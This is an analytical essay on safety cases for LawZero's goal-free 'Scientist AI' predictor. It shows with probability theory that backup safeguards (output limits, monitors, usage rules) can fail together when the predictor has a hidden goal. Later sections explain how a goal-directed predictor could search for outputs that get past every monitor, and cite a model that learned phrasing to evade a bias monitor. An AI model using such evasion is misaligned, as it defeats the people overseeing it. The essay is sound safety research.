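# Why Backup Safeguards Are Not Independent of the Claim That an AI Predictor Has No Goals

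## A predictor without goals and the safety argument around it

Several proposals for safe advanced AI start from a predictor, an AI system that takes a question and returns a probability for an answer. The predictor is designed to have no goals, so it estimates whether something is true without choosing its answers for their effect on the people who read them. The designers surround it with backup safeguards, such as a narrow limit on what it can output, a monitor that checks its answers, and rules about who may use it and for what. Backups exist largely to cover the case in which the designers were wrong about the predictor, so it matters how much protection they would still give if the predictor turned out to have goals.

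The goal-free claim is that the trained predictor does not choose its outputs to bring about outcomes in the world. The predictor has a hidden goal if it is disposed to choose outputs this way, but its designers did not specify that disposition and testing did not reveal it. If the predictor has a hidden goal, the goal-free claim is false.

The Scientist AI is a good design to examine because its designers have described both their reasons for claiming it has no goals and the safeguards around it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, leads the work at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) set out the research plan. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave a non-technical overview, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues,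 2026) followed with a formal safety argument. LawZero is still building the system, and the formal argument covers some parts, including the data processing, only as requirements for a future implementation.

### How the Scientist AI works

People write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, and a language model trained to continue their text learns those patterns along with the facts. LawZero therefore begins with contextualization, which rewrites each raw training text as a record of who claimed what, and when. In an example from Fornasiere and colleagues, the claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth is false, but the training data can include as a fact that Ptolemy wrote it. Only direct measurements, program executions and proven results enter as plain facts about the world. For everything else, the truth of the claim is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the system has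 to estimate from the rest of the evidence.

The predictor learns from these records. Given a context x and a statement y, it returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, an undated plain-language account, gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output is 0.05. Training pushes Q towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by averaging over all the available explanations of the data, with more weight on those that are simple and fit well. Another component, the explainer, can propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The predictor's scores for those statements then contribute to the final probability.

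The most important training restriction for the goal-free claim is what LawZero calls consequence-invariance. The training signal may depend on the fixed dataset and the prior (the starting weights on different explanations), but never on what happens in the world after someone uses an answer. Reinforcement learning from human approval violates this restriction because it rewards outputs for their effect on the person who judges them.

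Fornasiere and colleagues expect training to produce a predictor without goals. They reason that the network starts from random weights and so has no coherent goals, and that the ideal end point, a disinterested description of the world, has none either. In between, the network gets no signal about which answers led to which outcomes. The doubt concerns this intermediate stage, because a real network will stop short of the ideal. Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the trained network would only approximate the unique correct answer and that agentic behaviour might still emerge in unexpected ways, although they gave reasons for thinking it would not.

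The scaffold is ordinary code that stands between the predictor and the outside world. It does any planning, searching or tool use the system needs, in a form that people can read and audit. It also runs the guardrail, a check that withholds an answer when the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the chance of harm too much. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness, and the deployment layer compares those estimates with thresholds that people set in advance.

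Bengio and colleagues foresee the finished system helping scientists with research, checking the proposed actions of other AI agents, and helping to work out whether and how superintelligent AI can be built safely. In each role its numbers would influence high-stakes decisions, so a hidden goal would matter a great deal.

### The three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree, to explain why the absence of goals should make a very capable system safe.

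- Affordances are means of acting, the range of things a system can do to the world. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent and still have none.
- Goal-directedness is the tendency to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program has it, because it prefers winning to losing. So does a classifier whose designers artificially count one class double. A classifier that only learns to match its data does not.
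- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and to reason with it.

They claim that an AI system needs all three before it can pose the dangers they describe. Write A, G and I for the three pillars. The claim is then

danger requires A and G and I,

from which it follows that

the absence of A, or of G, or of I, is enough for safety.

An argument of this second kind is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes is enough to reach the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues themselves infer that removing any one property should suffice against "most categories of loss-of-control risk". The Scientist AI keeps intelligence and constrains the other two properties. They say that constraining one would have been enough in principle, but that they constrain both because safety needs redundancy and because agency is a matter of degree.

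On this picture, the predictor's limited affordances look like a backup for its lack of goals. If the predictor did have a goal, it could pursue that goal only through the numbers it returns.

Leaving the intelligence pillar aside, that reading is too quick, because the design's stated aim is to eliminate goal-directedness but only to reduce affordances. The inference above works only if a pillar is gone. If goal-directedness comes back, the system is highly intelligent and has both a goal and a small set of affordances, so no pillar is missing. The affordances are also larger than they look, since users act on the answers they get, a point that Bengio and colleagues make about question-answering systems in general. Fornasiere and colleagues state the principle more softly, and I think more accurately, when they write that removing any one pillar "substantially reduces the associated risks".

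A second difficulty is that the backup safeguard of limited affordances partly repeats the claim that the predictor has no goals. One reason for calling the affordances limited is that the predictor can only output probabilities, which would remain true even if it turned out to have a hidden goal. The other reason Bengio and colleagues give is that the system has no freedom in choosing its output, because it may only give its best estimate of the probability. This holds only if training has produced an honest estimator. A predictor with a hidden goal would choose probabilities for their effects, so it would have the freedom that the argument rules out.

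### Safety cases and their legs

Engineers have a standard format for arguments of this kind, called a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a structured argument for a top-level claim about a system's safety, for example that deploying the system poses no unacceptable risk. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists rail, cars, nuclear power, aviation, medicine, oil and gas, and defence among the industries that use safety cases. LawZero's press release for the formal argument, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also presents that argument as a formal safety case.

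A leg is one line of argument within a safety case. It consists of assumptions, evidence and reasoning, and should support the conclusion by itself. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, trace multi-legged arguments to cases such as Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where assessors used two legs to argue about how often the protection system's software would fail when called upon. In such arguments, one leg may draw on the quality of the design process and the other on direct evaluation of the finished software.

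Their worked example shows why anyone would want a second leg. Suppose testers put the protection software through 4,603 demands and see no failure. If the tests represent real operation, this gives 99% confidence that the software fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. Now suppose the assessors are only 99% sure that the tests do represent real operation. If they assume the worst whenever that assumption is false, their remaining doubt is at most

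0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 ≈ 0.02,

about twice the doubt they had before. More testing of the same kind shrinks the first term and leaves the second where it was. A second leg that does without the assumption can help where further testing cannot.

The argument is conjunctive within a leg, because every claim the leg depends on must hold, and disjunctive between legs, because the conclusion stands as long as one leg does. Each added assumption gives a leg another way to fail, whereas each added leg must also fail before the conclusion loses its support.

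The formal argument that Bengio and colleagues made in 2026 is conjunctive. Their full safety story has four ingredients. There must be a mathematical bound on the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor, dangerous predictors must be rare among all predictors with a similar training loss, training must be consequence-invariant, and nobody can have engineered the prior or the dataset to steer the result. If any of these fails, the other three do not fill the gap. In the pillars argument, by contrast, one claim is supposed to hold even if another fails.

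### A safety case with four legs

Suppose a developer wants to deploy a predictor to answer research questions and has to argue that this will not lead to a catastrophe. Her safety case has four parts.

1. Goal-free predictor. She argues from the training method and from tests that the predictor does not choose its outputs for their effects.
2. Output limit. The predictor can return only a probability for a stated question. It cannot write free text, run code or send messages, and she argues that so narrow a channel cannot carry a catastrophe.
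3. Monitor. A separate check examines each question and answer and blocks those that look dangerous. She argues that it would catch harmful outputs before anyone acted on them.
4. Deployment rules. Only vetted users may ask, they may ask only certain kinds of question, and a person must review any answer before acting on it. She argues that these rules would stop a harmful answer from turning into a harmful act.

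The first leg is the goal-free claim together with its evidence. The other three are fallback legs, meant to show that the system stays safe if the goal-free claim is false. The limit, the monitor and the rules are safeguards, and each fallback leg is an argument about one of them. A monitor can run exactly as its builders intended while the leg about it fails, because the argument assumed something false about the outputs the monitor would face.

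This four-leg case is illustrative, but LawZero's publications contain a rough counterpart to each leg. The Scientist AI returns probabilities, and the guardrail checks them before release. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that members of the public should be able to query the system only in a factual mode and should not be able to ask how agents would behave. Another instance of the system would filter out queries likely to cause significant harm. Lu and Bengio place the predictor inside a wider set of controls, including restricted permissions, independent verifiers and a silent monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions through a one-way channel.

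LawZero does not multiply together failure rates for these layers. The bound in its formal argument is the product of the share of dangerous predictors at a given level of training loss and the amount by which training might enlarge that share. Lu and Bengio call the additional controls "heterogeneous and partially independent", which is a much weaker claim than independence. An objection to multiplying failure rates therefore doesn't apply to LawZero's mathematics, but it does apply to a developer or regulator who looks at a design with four layers and concludes that a catastrophe would require four independent failures.

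## Conditional failure and when probabilities may be multiplied

Suppose the developer with the four-leg safety case puts a number on each leg. She allows a 0.1 chance that the predictor has a hidden goal, a 0.1 chance that the argument about the output limit fails, 0.05 for the monitor and 0.1 for the deployment rules. If she multiplies them, the chance that all four legs fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00005,

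or one in 20,000. That is a striking result from four legs, none of which she trusts beyond 95%.

Each of her numbers is a marginal failure probability, the chance that a leg fails averaged over all cases, whether or not the other legs fail. A given predictor either has a hidden goal or doesn't, so her 0.1 probability that it has one needs interpretation. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, face the same difficulty with the claim that software has no faults. They read the probability of a fault as the share of faulty programs among those that comparable engineering processes might have produced. On that reading, the developer expects one in ten predictors built her way to have a hidden goal. She could also treat 0.1 as her degree of belief, and the arithmetic would be the same.

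### The chain rule

Write H for the hidden goal, and L, M and R for the failure of the legs about the output limit, the monitor and the rules. The vertical bar means "given". The probability that all four legs fail is

P(H and L and M and R) = P(H) × P(L | H) × P(M | H, L) × P(R | H, L, M).

This is the chain rule, which holds for any four events because it follows from applying the definition of conditional probability, P(L | H) = P(H and L) / P(H), three times. Every factor after P(H) is a conditional failure probability, the chance that a leg fails given that certain other legs have failed.

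The developer's product uses P(L) in place of P(L | H), P(M) in place of P(M | H, L), and P(R) in place of P(R | H, L, M). These substitutions are justified if the failures are independent, meaning that learning that some have occurred doesn't change the probability of the others. Showing that each pair of failures is independent would not be enough. If you toss two fair coins, any two of the events "the first is heads", "the second is heads" and "the coins match" are independent, but all three happen together with probability 1/4, while the product of their probabilities is 1/8.

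Now keep the developer's marginals and change only what happens after a hidden goal. Let the output limit fail with probability 0.5 given a hidden goal, the monitor with probability 0.6 given both of those failures, and the rules with probability 0.8 given all three. Then

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.024,

about one in 42, which is 480 times the developer's figure.

A safeguard's overall failure probability can stay the same even if it is much more likely to fail when there is a hidden goal. For the output limit, cases with a hidden goal contribute 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the overall failure probability. If the limit fails in about 5.6% of the remaining cases, they contribute 0.9 × 0.056 ≈ 0.05, and the total is 0.1 as before. The limit is 90% reliable on average but only 50% reliable when there is a hidden goal, which is the case the developer added it for. Hidden goals are uncommon by her own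 estimate, so these cases have little weight in the average.

If the predictor has a hidden goal, the three backup safeguards in this example all fail with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. The chance of a hidden goal is 0.1, so the chance that every part of her safety case fails is 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024. The safeguards therefore reduce the risk by a factor of about four, rather than the factor of 2,000 she calculated by multiplication. The chance of a catastrophe could be lower than 0.024, since a predictor with a hidden goal and a clear path to harm might still not cause any.

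### What the marginals alone allow

The developer may have no idea how the failures relate to one another. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, set out what she can still conclude. They use the Fréchet bounds, which the mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935. For n failures with marginal probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

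max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n fail) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

The upper bound holds because the monitor fails whenever all the legs fail, so joint failure can't be more common than monitor failure. The lower bound holds because the chance of at least one leg holding is at most the sum of the chances that each holds, which is n − (p₁ + … + pₙ). The chance that all the legs fail is therefore at least 1 − n + (p₁ + … + pₙ).

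With the developer's numbers the sum is 0.35, and 0.35 − 3 is negative, so the lower bound is 0. The upper bound is 0.05, the monitor's failure probability, because it is the smallest of the four. The joint probability is 0 if the monitor never fails when the predictor has a hidden goal, and 0.05 if the monitor fails only when the other three legs have failed too. Varying the overlap between failures can produce any value in between.

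So her four marginal failure probabilities are compatible with any joint failure probability from 0 to 0.05, where 0.05 is the failure probability of her best leg, the monitor. The other three legs may well reduce the joint probability, but she can't tell from the marginals alone. Until she knows something about how the failures depend on each other, she can claim no more than if she had submitted only the monitor leg.

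Knowing the direction of the dependence narrows the range a little. If earlier failures never make the next one less likely than it is on average, every factor in the chain rule is at least as large as the corresponding marginal probability. The joint probability then lies between 0.00005 and 0.05, and the developer's product is the lowest value in that range. Dependence can also make a second failure less likely. Ferson and colleagues give the example of two redundant safety systems where one always responds first to a particular kind of stimulus, so that it wears out while the other is spared. Something similar could happen with a predictor if signs of a goal led staff to tighten the rules. But someone would have to notice those signs, and the last factor in the chain rule concerns cases in which the monitor has already failed.

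Assuming independence is much less dangerous within a single leg. Barrett and colleagues studied a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse, with seven components that all had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component. Multiplying the confidences assumes independence and gives 0.993⁷ ≈ 95.2%. Adding up the doubts, 7 × 0.7%, gives 95.1% without that assumption. If the doubts overlapped completely, the answer would be 99.3%, so independence is close to the worst case in this conjunctive argument. Between legs it is close to the best case, because it gives a joint failure probability of 0.00005, almost at the bottom of a range that runs to 0.05. Multiplying is therefore slightly pessimistic within a leg, but an analyst who carries the habit over to joint failures will be very optimistic.

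### When multiplying is safe

Engineers ran into this problem with systems that have two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Littlewood and Rushby write that if each channel fails on one demand in a thousand, it would be wrong to claim that the pair fails on one in a million. Some demands are harder than others, so when one channel fails, the demand is more likely to be a hard one, and the other channel is more likely to fail too.

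Suppose one demand in a hundred is hard, and each of two channels fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the easy ones. Each channel's marginal failure probability is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the channels fail independently given the difficulty of the demand, they fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. This is a hundred times the one in a million obtained by multiplying the marginal probabilities.

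There is an important exception, which Littlewood and Rushby work out for systems like the Sizewell B reactor protection. The primary system there had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly call it faultless. The secondary system was hard-wired and simple enough that one might claim it had no design faults at all. Let p_A be the chance that the complex channel fails on a random demand and p_B the chance that the simple channel has some fault. Assume, pessimistically, that a faulty simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Then, for known values of p_A and p_B, the system fails on a random demand with probability at most

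p_A × p_B.

The two probabilities can be multiplied because knowing that the simple channel has a fault somewhere doesn't help predict whether the complex channel will fail on the next demand. This removes the main obstacle to multiplying them, though an assessor who is unsure of their values still has to allow for the possibility that her beliefs about them are linked.

The developer can't use the same proof to justify multiplying the safeguards' estimated failure rate by the 0.1 chance of a hidden goal (H). Her case has a similar structure, since the goal-free claim is all or nothing, like the claim that a channel has no faults, and the safeguards are the fallible channel behind it. But the step in the proof that permits the multiplication doesn't hold for her case. At Sizewell B, the demands come from the state of the reactor, and a fault in the hard-wired system doesn't change them. The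 safeguards around a predictor have to deal with the predictor's own outputs, and a hidden goal changes those outputs. She would need to show that P(safeguards fail | H) equals P(safeguards fail), and a goal that works by choosing outputs is a strong reason to doubt it.

An assessor can avoid assuming independence by treating it as a claim that needs its own support. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) does this in an example about whether a program contains unreachable code. An assessor is 95% confident based on testing and 90% confident based on static analysis, which examines code without running it. Multiplying the doubts gives 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so her combined confidence is 99.5%. This calculation requires the two lines of evidence to be diverse and independent. If she is only 90% confident that they are, her overall confidence falls to 89.5%,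 which is less than testing alone gave her. This method is severe, because it gives the evidence no credit if the condition fails, but it makes her account for her doubt about independence.

### Testing in the wrong branch

To measure how often each safeguard fails, the developer runs the predictor on a large set of questions, some seeded with dangerous material, and counts how often the monitor lets a bad answer through. She does the same for the output limit and the rules.

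If the predictor behaves honestly throughout, the bad answers in her sample are honest errors, wrong outputs that come from limited data or computation and serve no goal. Her count therefore estimates P(M | not H), the monitor's failure rate when there is no hidden goal. But she needs the backup safeguards when there is a hidden goal, so the relevant number is P(M | H, L). She can't estimate that number from a predictor that has a hidden goal but behaves honestly during the tests either, because the monitor is still tested only on honest behaviour.

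The size of the gap is easy to work out for the output limit, whose overall failure probability is

P(L) = P(H) × P(L | H) + P(not H) × P(L | not H).

If extensive testing puts P(L | not H) at 0.056, as in the worked example, the second term is about 0.05. With a 0.1 chance of a hidden goal, the first term can be anything from 0, if the limit never fails against a predictor with a goal, to 0.1, if it always fails. The tests are equally consistent with both extremes. Running ten times as many would make the 0.056 estimate more precise without reducing the uncertainty about P(L | H).

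This is worse than the usual problem with rare joint failures, which Butler and Finelli describe for aircraft control in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider three separately written versions of a program that vote on each output. Suppose each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions are independent, a coincident error should occur about once in ten billion hours. Suppose the true rate is once in ten million. A team could test for 100 years, most likely see no coincident error, conclude that the versions are independent, and so underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred. Longer tests could in principle expose that mistake. More testing wouldn't help a developer who tests only goal-free predictors, because the event she is worried about can't happen in her tests.

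She could try to move to the right branch by training a predictor to have a goal and testing her safeguards against it. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) explains why the results would be hard to interpret. The paper is about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. To validate a detector for it, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the paper argues that they currently lack such examples.

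One of Smith and colleagues' examples is a model that other researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It is probably carrying out a trained reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. A less obvious case is a model that summarises loan applications. The training data rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues can't tell from this behaviour whether the model planned the concealment or just picked up a habit of phrasing. They guess it was a habit, because the task was so narrow.

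The difference matters for the conditional probabilities because a model that plans would change its outputs if its beliefs about the monitor changed, whereas a reflex would not. If a safeguard catches 95% of planted reflexes, the developer has learned P(M | planted reflex) but still needs an argument for inferring P(M | H) from it. Smith and colleagues do think model organisms are promising, and they recommend making small changes to a model's situation to see whether its behaviour tracks its beliefs. Such tests are much better evidence than more trials on an honest predictor, but inferring P(M | H) from them still requires judgement.

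### The objection that the conditional numbers are invented

The values 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 are invented, and a sceptic will object that invented inputs can produce any answer. But the developer's multiplication also relies on conditional probabilities that nobody has measured. By assuming independence, she sets P(L | H) to 0.1, P(M | H, L) to 0.05 and P(R | H, L, M) to 0.1. Ferson and colleagues list among the common myths of risk analysis the idea that a lack of evidence about dependence by itself justifies assuming independence.

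The conclusion also does not depend on the particular values in the example. The table below keeps all four marginal probabilities fixed and varies only the conditional probabilities.

| P(L given H) | P(M given H, L) | P(R given H, L, M) | All four legs fail | Multiple of the independent figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.00135 | 27 |
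| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.024 | 480 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1,000 |

In the second row, each safeguard's chance of failure is only twice its marginal probability, and the monitor still works nine times out of ten. But the joint probability of failure is eight times as high, because the three increases multiply. Someone who rejects the fourth row as alarmist would still have to explain why the second row's estimates are too high before returning to the first.

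The Fréchet bounds use neither set of conditional probabilities, but they do depend on the marginals, which are partly guesswork too, especially the 0.1 for a hidden goal. The bounds are also wide, which will frustrate decision-makers who want a single figure. In Butler and Finelli's voting system, for example, if each version fails on one input in a million and runs once a second, assuming independence gives a failure probability of about one in a hundred million for an hour's operation. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

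The wide range makes clear that the developer needs some claim about dependence to get below 0.05. That claim could come from a study of shared failure modes, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) proposes for alignment techniques, or from a method of combining legs that assumes less than independence. To keep both her one in 20,000 figure and her 0.1 chance of a hidden goal, she has to argue that the three fallback legs would all fail in no more than one in 2,000 of the cases where the predictor has such a goal.

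## Chance faults, common causes and deliberate search

Whether the developer can defend her figure of one in 2,000 depends on why the safeguards would fail together. They could fail by coincidence, because something is hard for all of them, or because the predictor picks its output to get past them. Depending on the reason, the joint failure rate of the same two safeguards can vary by a factor of up to 10,000.

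### One pair of safeguards and three joint miss rates

Suppose a predictor could give 10,000 outputs that would be dangerous if people acted on them, and each of two safeguards misses 100 of these, or 1%. The outputs a safeguard misses are its gaps.

If the two safeguards' gaps are independent, the second misses about 1% of the 100 outputs that the first misses, so about one output gets past both. If a predictor gives dangerous outputs only by mistake, and gives each of the 10,000 equally often, then about 0.01% of its dangerous outputs get past both safeguards.

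The gaps might instead coincide. If the developer tuned both safeguards on the same examples, both might miss the same 100 outputs. The joint miss rate would then be 1%, and the second safeguard would add nothing to the first. A condition that makes several legs fail together without anyone intending it, such as this shared tuning, is called a common cause.

Now suppose the predictor has a hidden goal that any of the 10,000 outputs would serve equally well. If it can find the gaps and choose among them, it will pick an output that both safeguards miss, and the joint miss rate approaches 100%. This is adversarial dependence, in which safeguards fail together because a goal-directed system looks for outputs that get past all of them. It can occur even when the gaps are independent and only one output in 10,000 gets through, because the predictor needs only one.

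To put this in symbols, write q(x) for the probability that a dangerous output is x, and let g(x) be 1 if both safeguards miss x and 0 otherwise. The joint miss rate is

Σ q(x) × g(x).

A common cause changes g by making the gaps overlap, while a search changes q by shifting the predictor's outputs onto the gaps. If g(x) = 1 for even a single x, the sum can reach 1, because a search can concentrate q on that x. The developer's tests estimate the sum for the q of her test set, and a predictor with a goal would have a different q.

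This is consistent with the Fréchet bound, under which two safeguards can't fail together more often than the better one fails alone. The 1% figure applies to outputs that nobody selected. Once the predictor selects them, each safeguard alone also misses nearly everything, so the bound rises to nearly 100%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives an example of ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing. Deliberate search can raise that probability above 0.1, because it can also find outputs that defeat the one technique that still gave 90% protection.

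Partial repairs also reduce honest errors but do little against a predictor that can find the gaps left open. Suppose the two safeguards share the same 100 gaps and the developer closes 90. Honest errors now get through 0.1% of the time instead of 1%. A predictor that can find the remaining ten still succeeds nearly 100% of the time until the developer closes them all or makes them too hard to find.

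### Uneven difficulty

Safeguards can share a cause of failure even if separate teams build them without communicating. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why this can happen with programs that separate teams write to the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's output.

They imagine a whole population of programmers who could have written the program. Let θ(x) be the share of that population whose program fails on input x, so that θ measures how hard x is. If inputs X arrive at random, a randomly chosen program fails with average probability p = E[θ(X)], where E stands for the average over inputs. Now choose two programs at random and give both the same input x. They both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, this gives

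P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = p² + Var(θ(X)).

The first term is the figure that independence would give. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every input that occurs is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with a pair of coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, slightly more than 0.25. The coins don't affect each other and are dependent only because they face the same condition.

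In reliable systems, the variance can make up nearly all of the joint failure rate. It accounts for 99% in the earlier example of two channels that fail only on hard demands. Adding a third channel of the same kind would divide the joint failure rate by ten, compared with a thousand if the channels failed independently.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty, so they tried distributions they thought plausible. In one, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. The average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. Voting among five programs reduces this rate by a factor of about 100, while the independent model predicts a factor of more than 100,000. A designer who needed a failure probability below one in a billion would want seventeen programs instead of the five that the independent model predicts.

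The formula gives an average over all pairs of programs the population could supply. A particular pair may fail together less often than that average, or never.

An AI developer's safeguards are also less alike than two programs for the same task. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts the model to unlike roles, such as an AI that writes software and another that checks it. For two safeguards with miss probabilities m₁(x) and m₂(x), the same reasoning gives

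P(both miss) = E[m₁] × E[m₂] + Cov(m₁, m₂).

The covariance is positive if the outputs that are hard for one safeguard tend to be hard for the other. It can be negative if the designers pick methods with opposite weaknesses, and the pair then does better than it would if their failures were independent. This is the best argument for building a monitor on different principles from the other safeguards instead of adding a second copy of one of them.

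Ghanem proposes measuring such dependence by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independence predicts. For two safeguards that each miss 1%, this ratio is 1 if the gaps are independent and 100 if they coincide. But the ratio is only as good as the test items, and Ghanem warns that an adversary who learns those items can optimise against them. Even a ratio of 1 describes only how much the gaps overlap across the test set. It does not measure how easily a predictor could find the place where they overlap.

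### Programs that fail on the same inputs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested independence directly. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

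Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 cases two or more failed together, and on two of those cases eight did. That is about ten times the 126 or so cases that their test statistic implies independence would have produced. They rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, which required a statistic of 2.33, and theirs was 100.51.

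The faults they describe help explain this. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from both universities shared some failures. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment at another institute ran into ambiguities. They thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

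They cautioned that the result concerned one problem and fairly short programs. It showed only that redundancy might help less than the independent model predicts, not that it was useless.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The researchers used the original specification and combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Across a million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

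Changing the tool or the language helped less than one might hope. Both programs failed at least once in 158 of the pairs from different tools, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them, and the two are not always the same.

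Redundancy still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419. Voting corrects a program's mistake only when the other two programs get that input right.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern on a wider set of tasks. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages. Voting among five solutions raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have given. When all the solutions came from one model, voting gave less than 30% of that gain. Choosing different models helped more than changing the language or the wording of the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues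 also inspected the code by hand and found that even solutions that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault.

These ratios don't transfer directly to safeguards, since a program that computes a launch decision is very different from a monitor that reads answers. If a tenfold excess did apply to two safeguards that each miss 1% of cases, 0.1% would get past both, a tenth of what one safeguard alone would miss. Common causes of this size would reduce the value of a second safeguard but not eliminate it. However, none of the inputs in these experiments came from a system with the goal of making the programs fail, so the results apply only to unintentional errors.

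### What a search requires

For a predictor with a hidden goal to push the joint failure rate towards 100%, five things have to be true.

1. The safeguards obstruct its goal.
2. It has latitude, meaning that several outputs would serve the goal and it can choose among them.
3. At least one of those outputs gets past every safeguard.
4. It can model the safeguards well enough to recognise such an output.
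5. Its failed attempts don't expose it.

A hidden goal need not bring a predictor into conflict with its safeguards. For example, a predictor might be disposed to slightly adjust its weather forecasts so that people find them useful, and a monitor that blocks dangerous answers would never stop it. The 2025 research plan for the Scientist AI argues that almost any goal can lead to subgoals such as self-preservation, which would eventually create a conflict. But that argument is about agents that plan ahead, and a predictor whose goal extends no further than its current answer has much less use for self-preservation. Whether training could produce either kind of goal is a separate question.

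A predictor with a goal can depart from its best estimate only by as much as its users will accept as honest error. Large departures stand out when the truth soon becomes known, as with a forecast of tomorrow's rain. The predictor has more room to depart on questions that nobody can check for years.

The amount of latitude also affects whether a usable gap exists. Each safeguard may have gaps without there being any output that all of them miss. Suppose 100 outputs would serve the goal, and each falls into a given safeguard's gaps with probability 1%. If two safeguards have independent gaps, the chance that at least one of the 100 gets past both is

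1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

If the gaps coincide, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. With 10,000 suitable outputs, independent gaps give 63% too, and with coinciding gaps success is practically certain. So independence between safeguards still helps against a search, particularly when the predictor has few outputs to choose from. It makes a common gap rarer, and a hundred times as many candidates are needed to make up for it. (These figures treat the candidates as unrelated to one another. Real candidates tend to resemble each other, and a safeguard that misses one may well miss its neighbours.)

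A formal proof could rule out gaps in a safeguard for whatever property it covers. Software can guarantee, for instance, that the predictor returns a number between 0 and 1. Few people would claim a comparable proof for "no answer that contributes to a catastrophe". Tests are weaker evidence. If a safeguard misses nothing in a million random trials, the developer can be about 95% confident that its miss rate is below three in a million. That is excellent protection against chance errors, but a deliberate search may need to find only one output that the safeguard misses.

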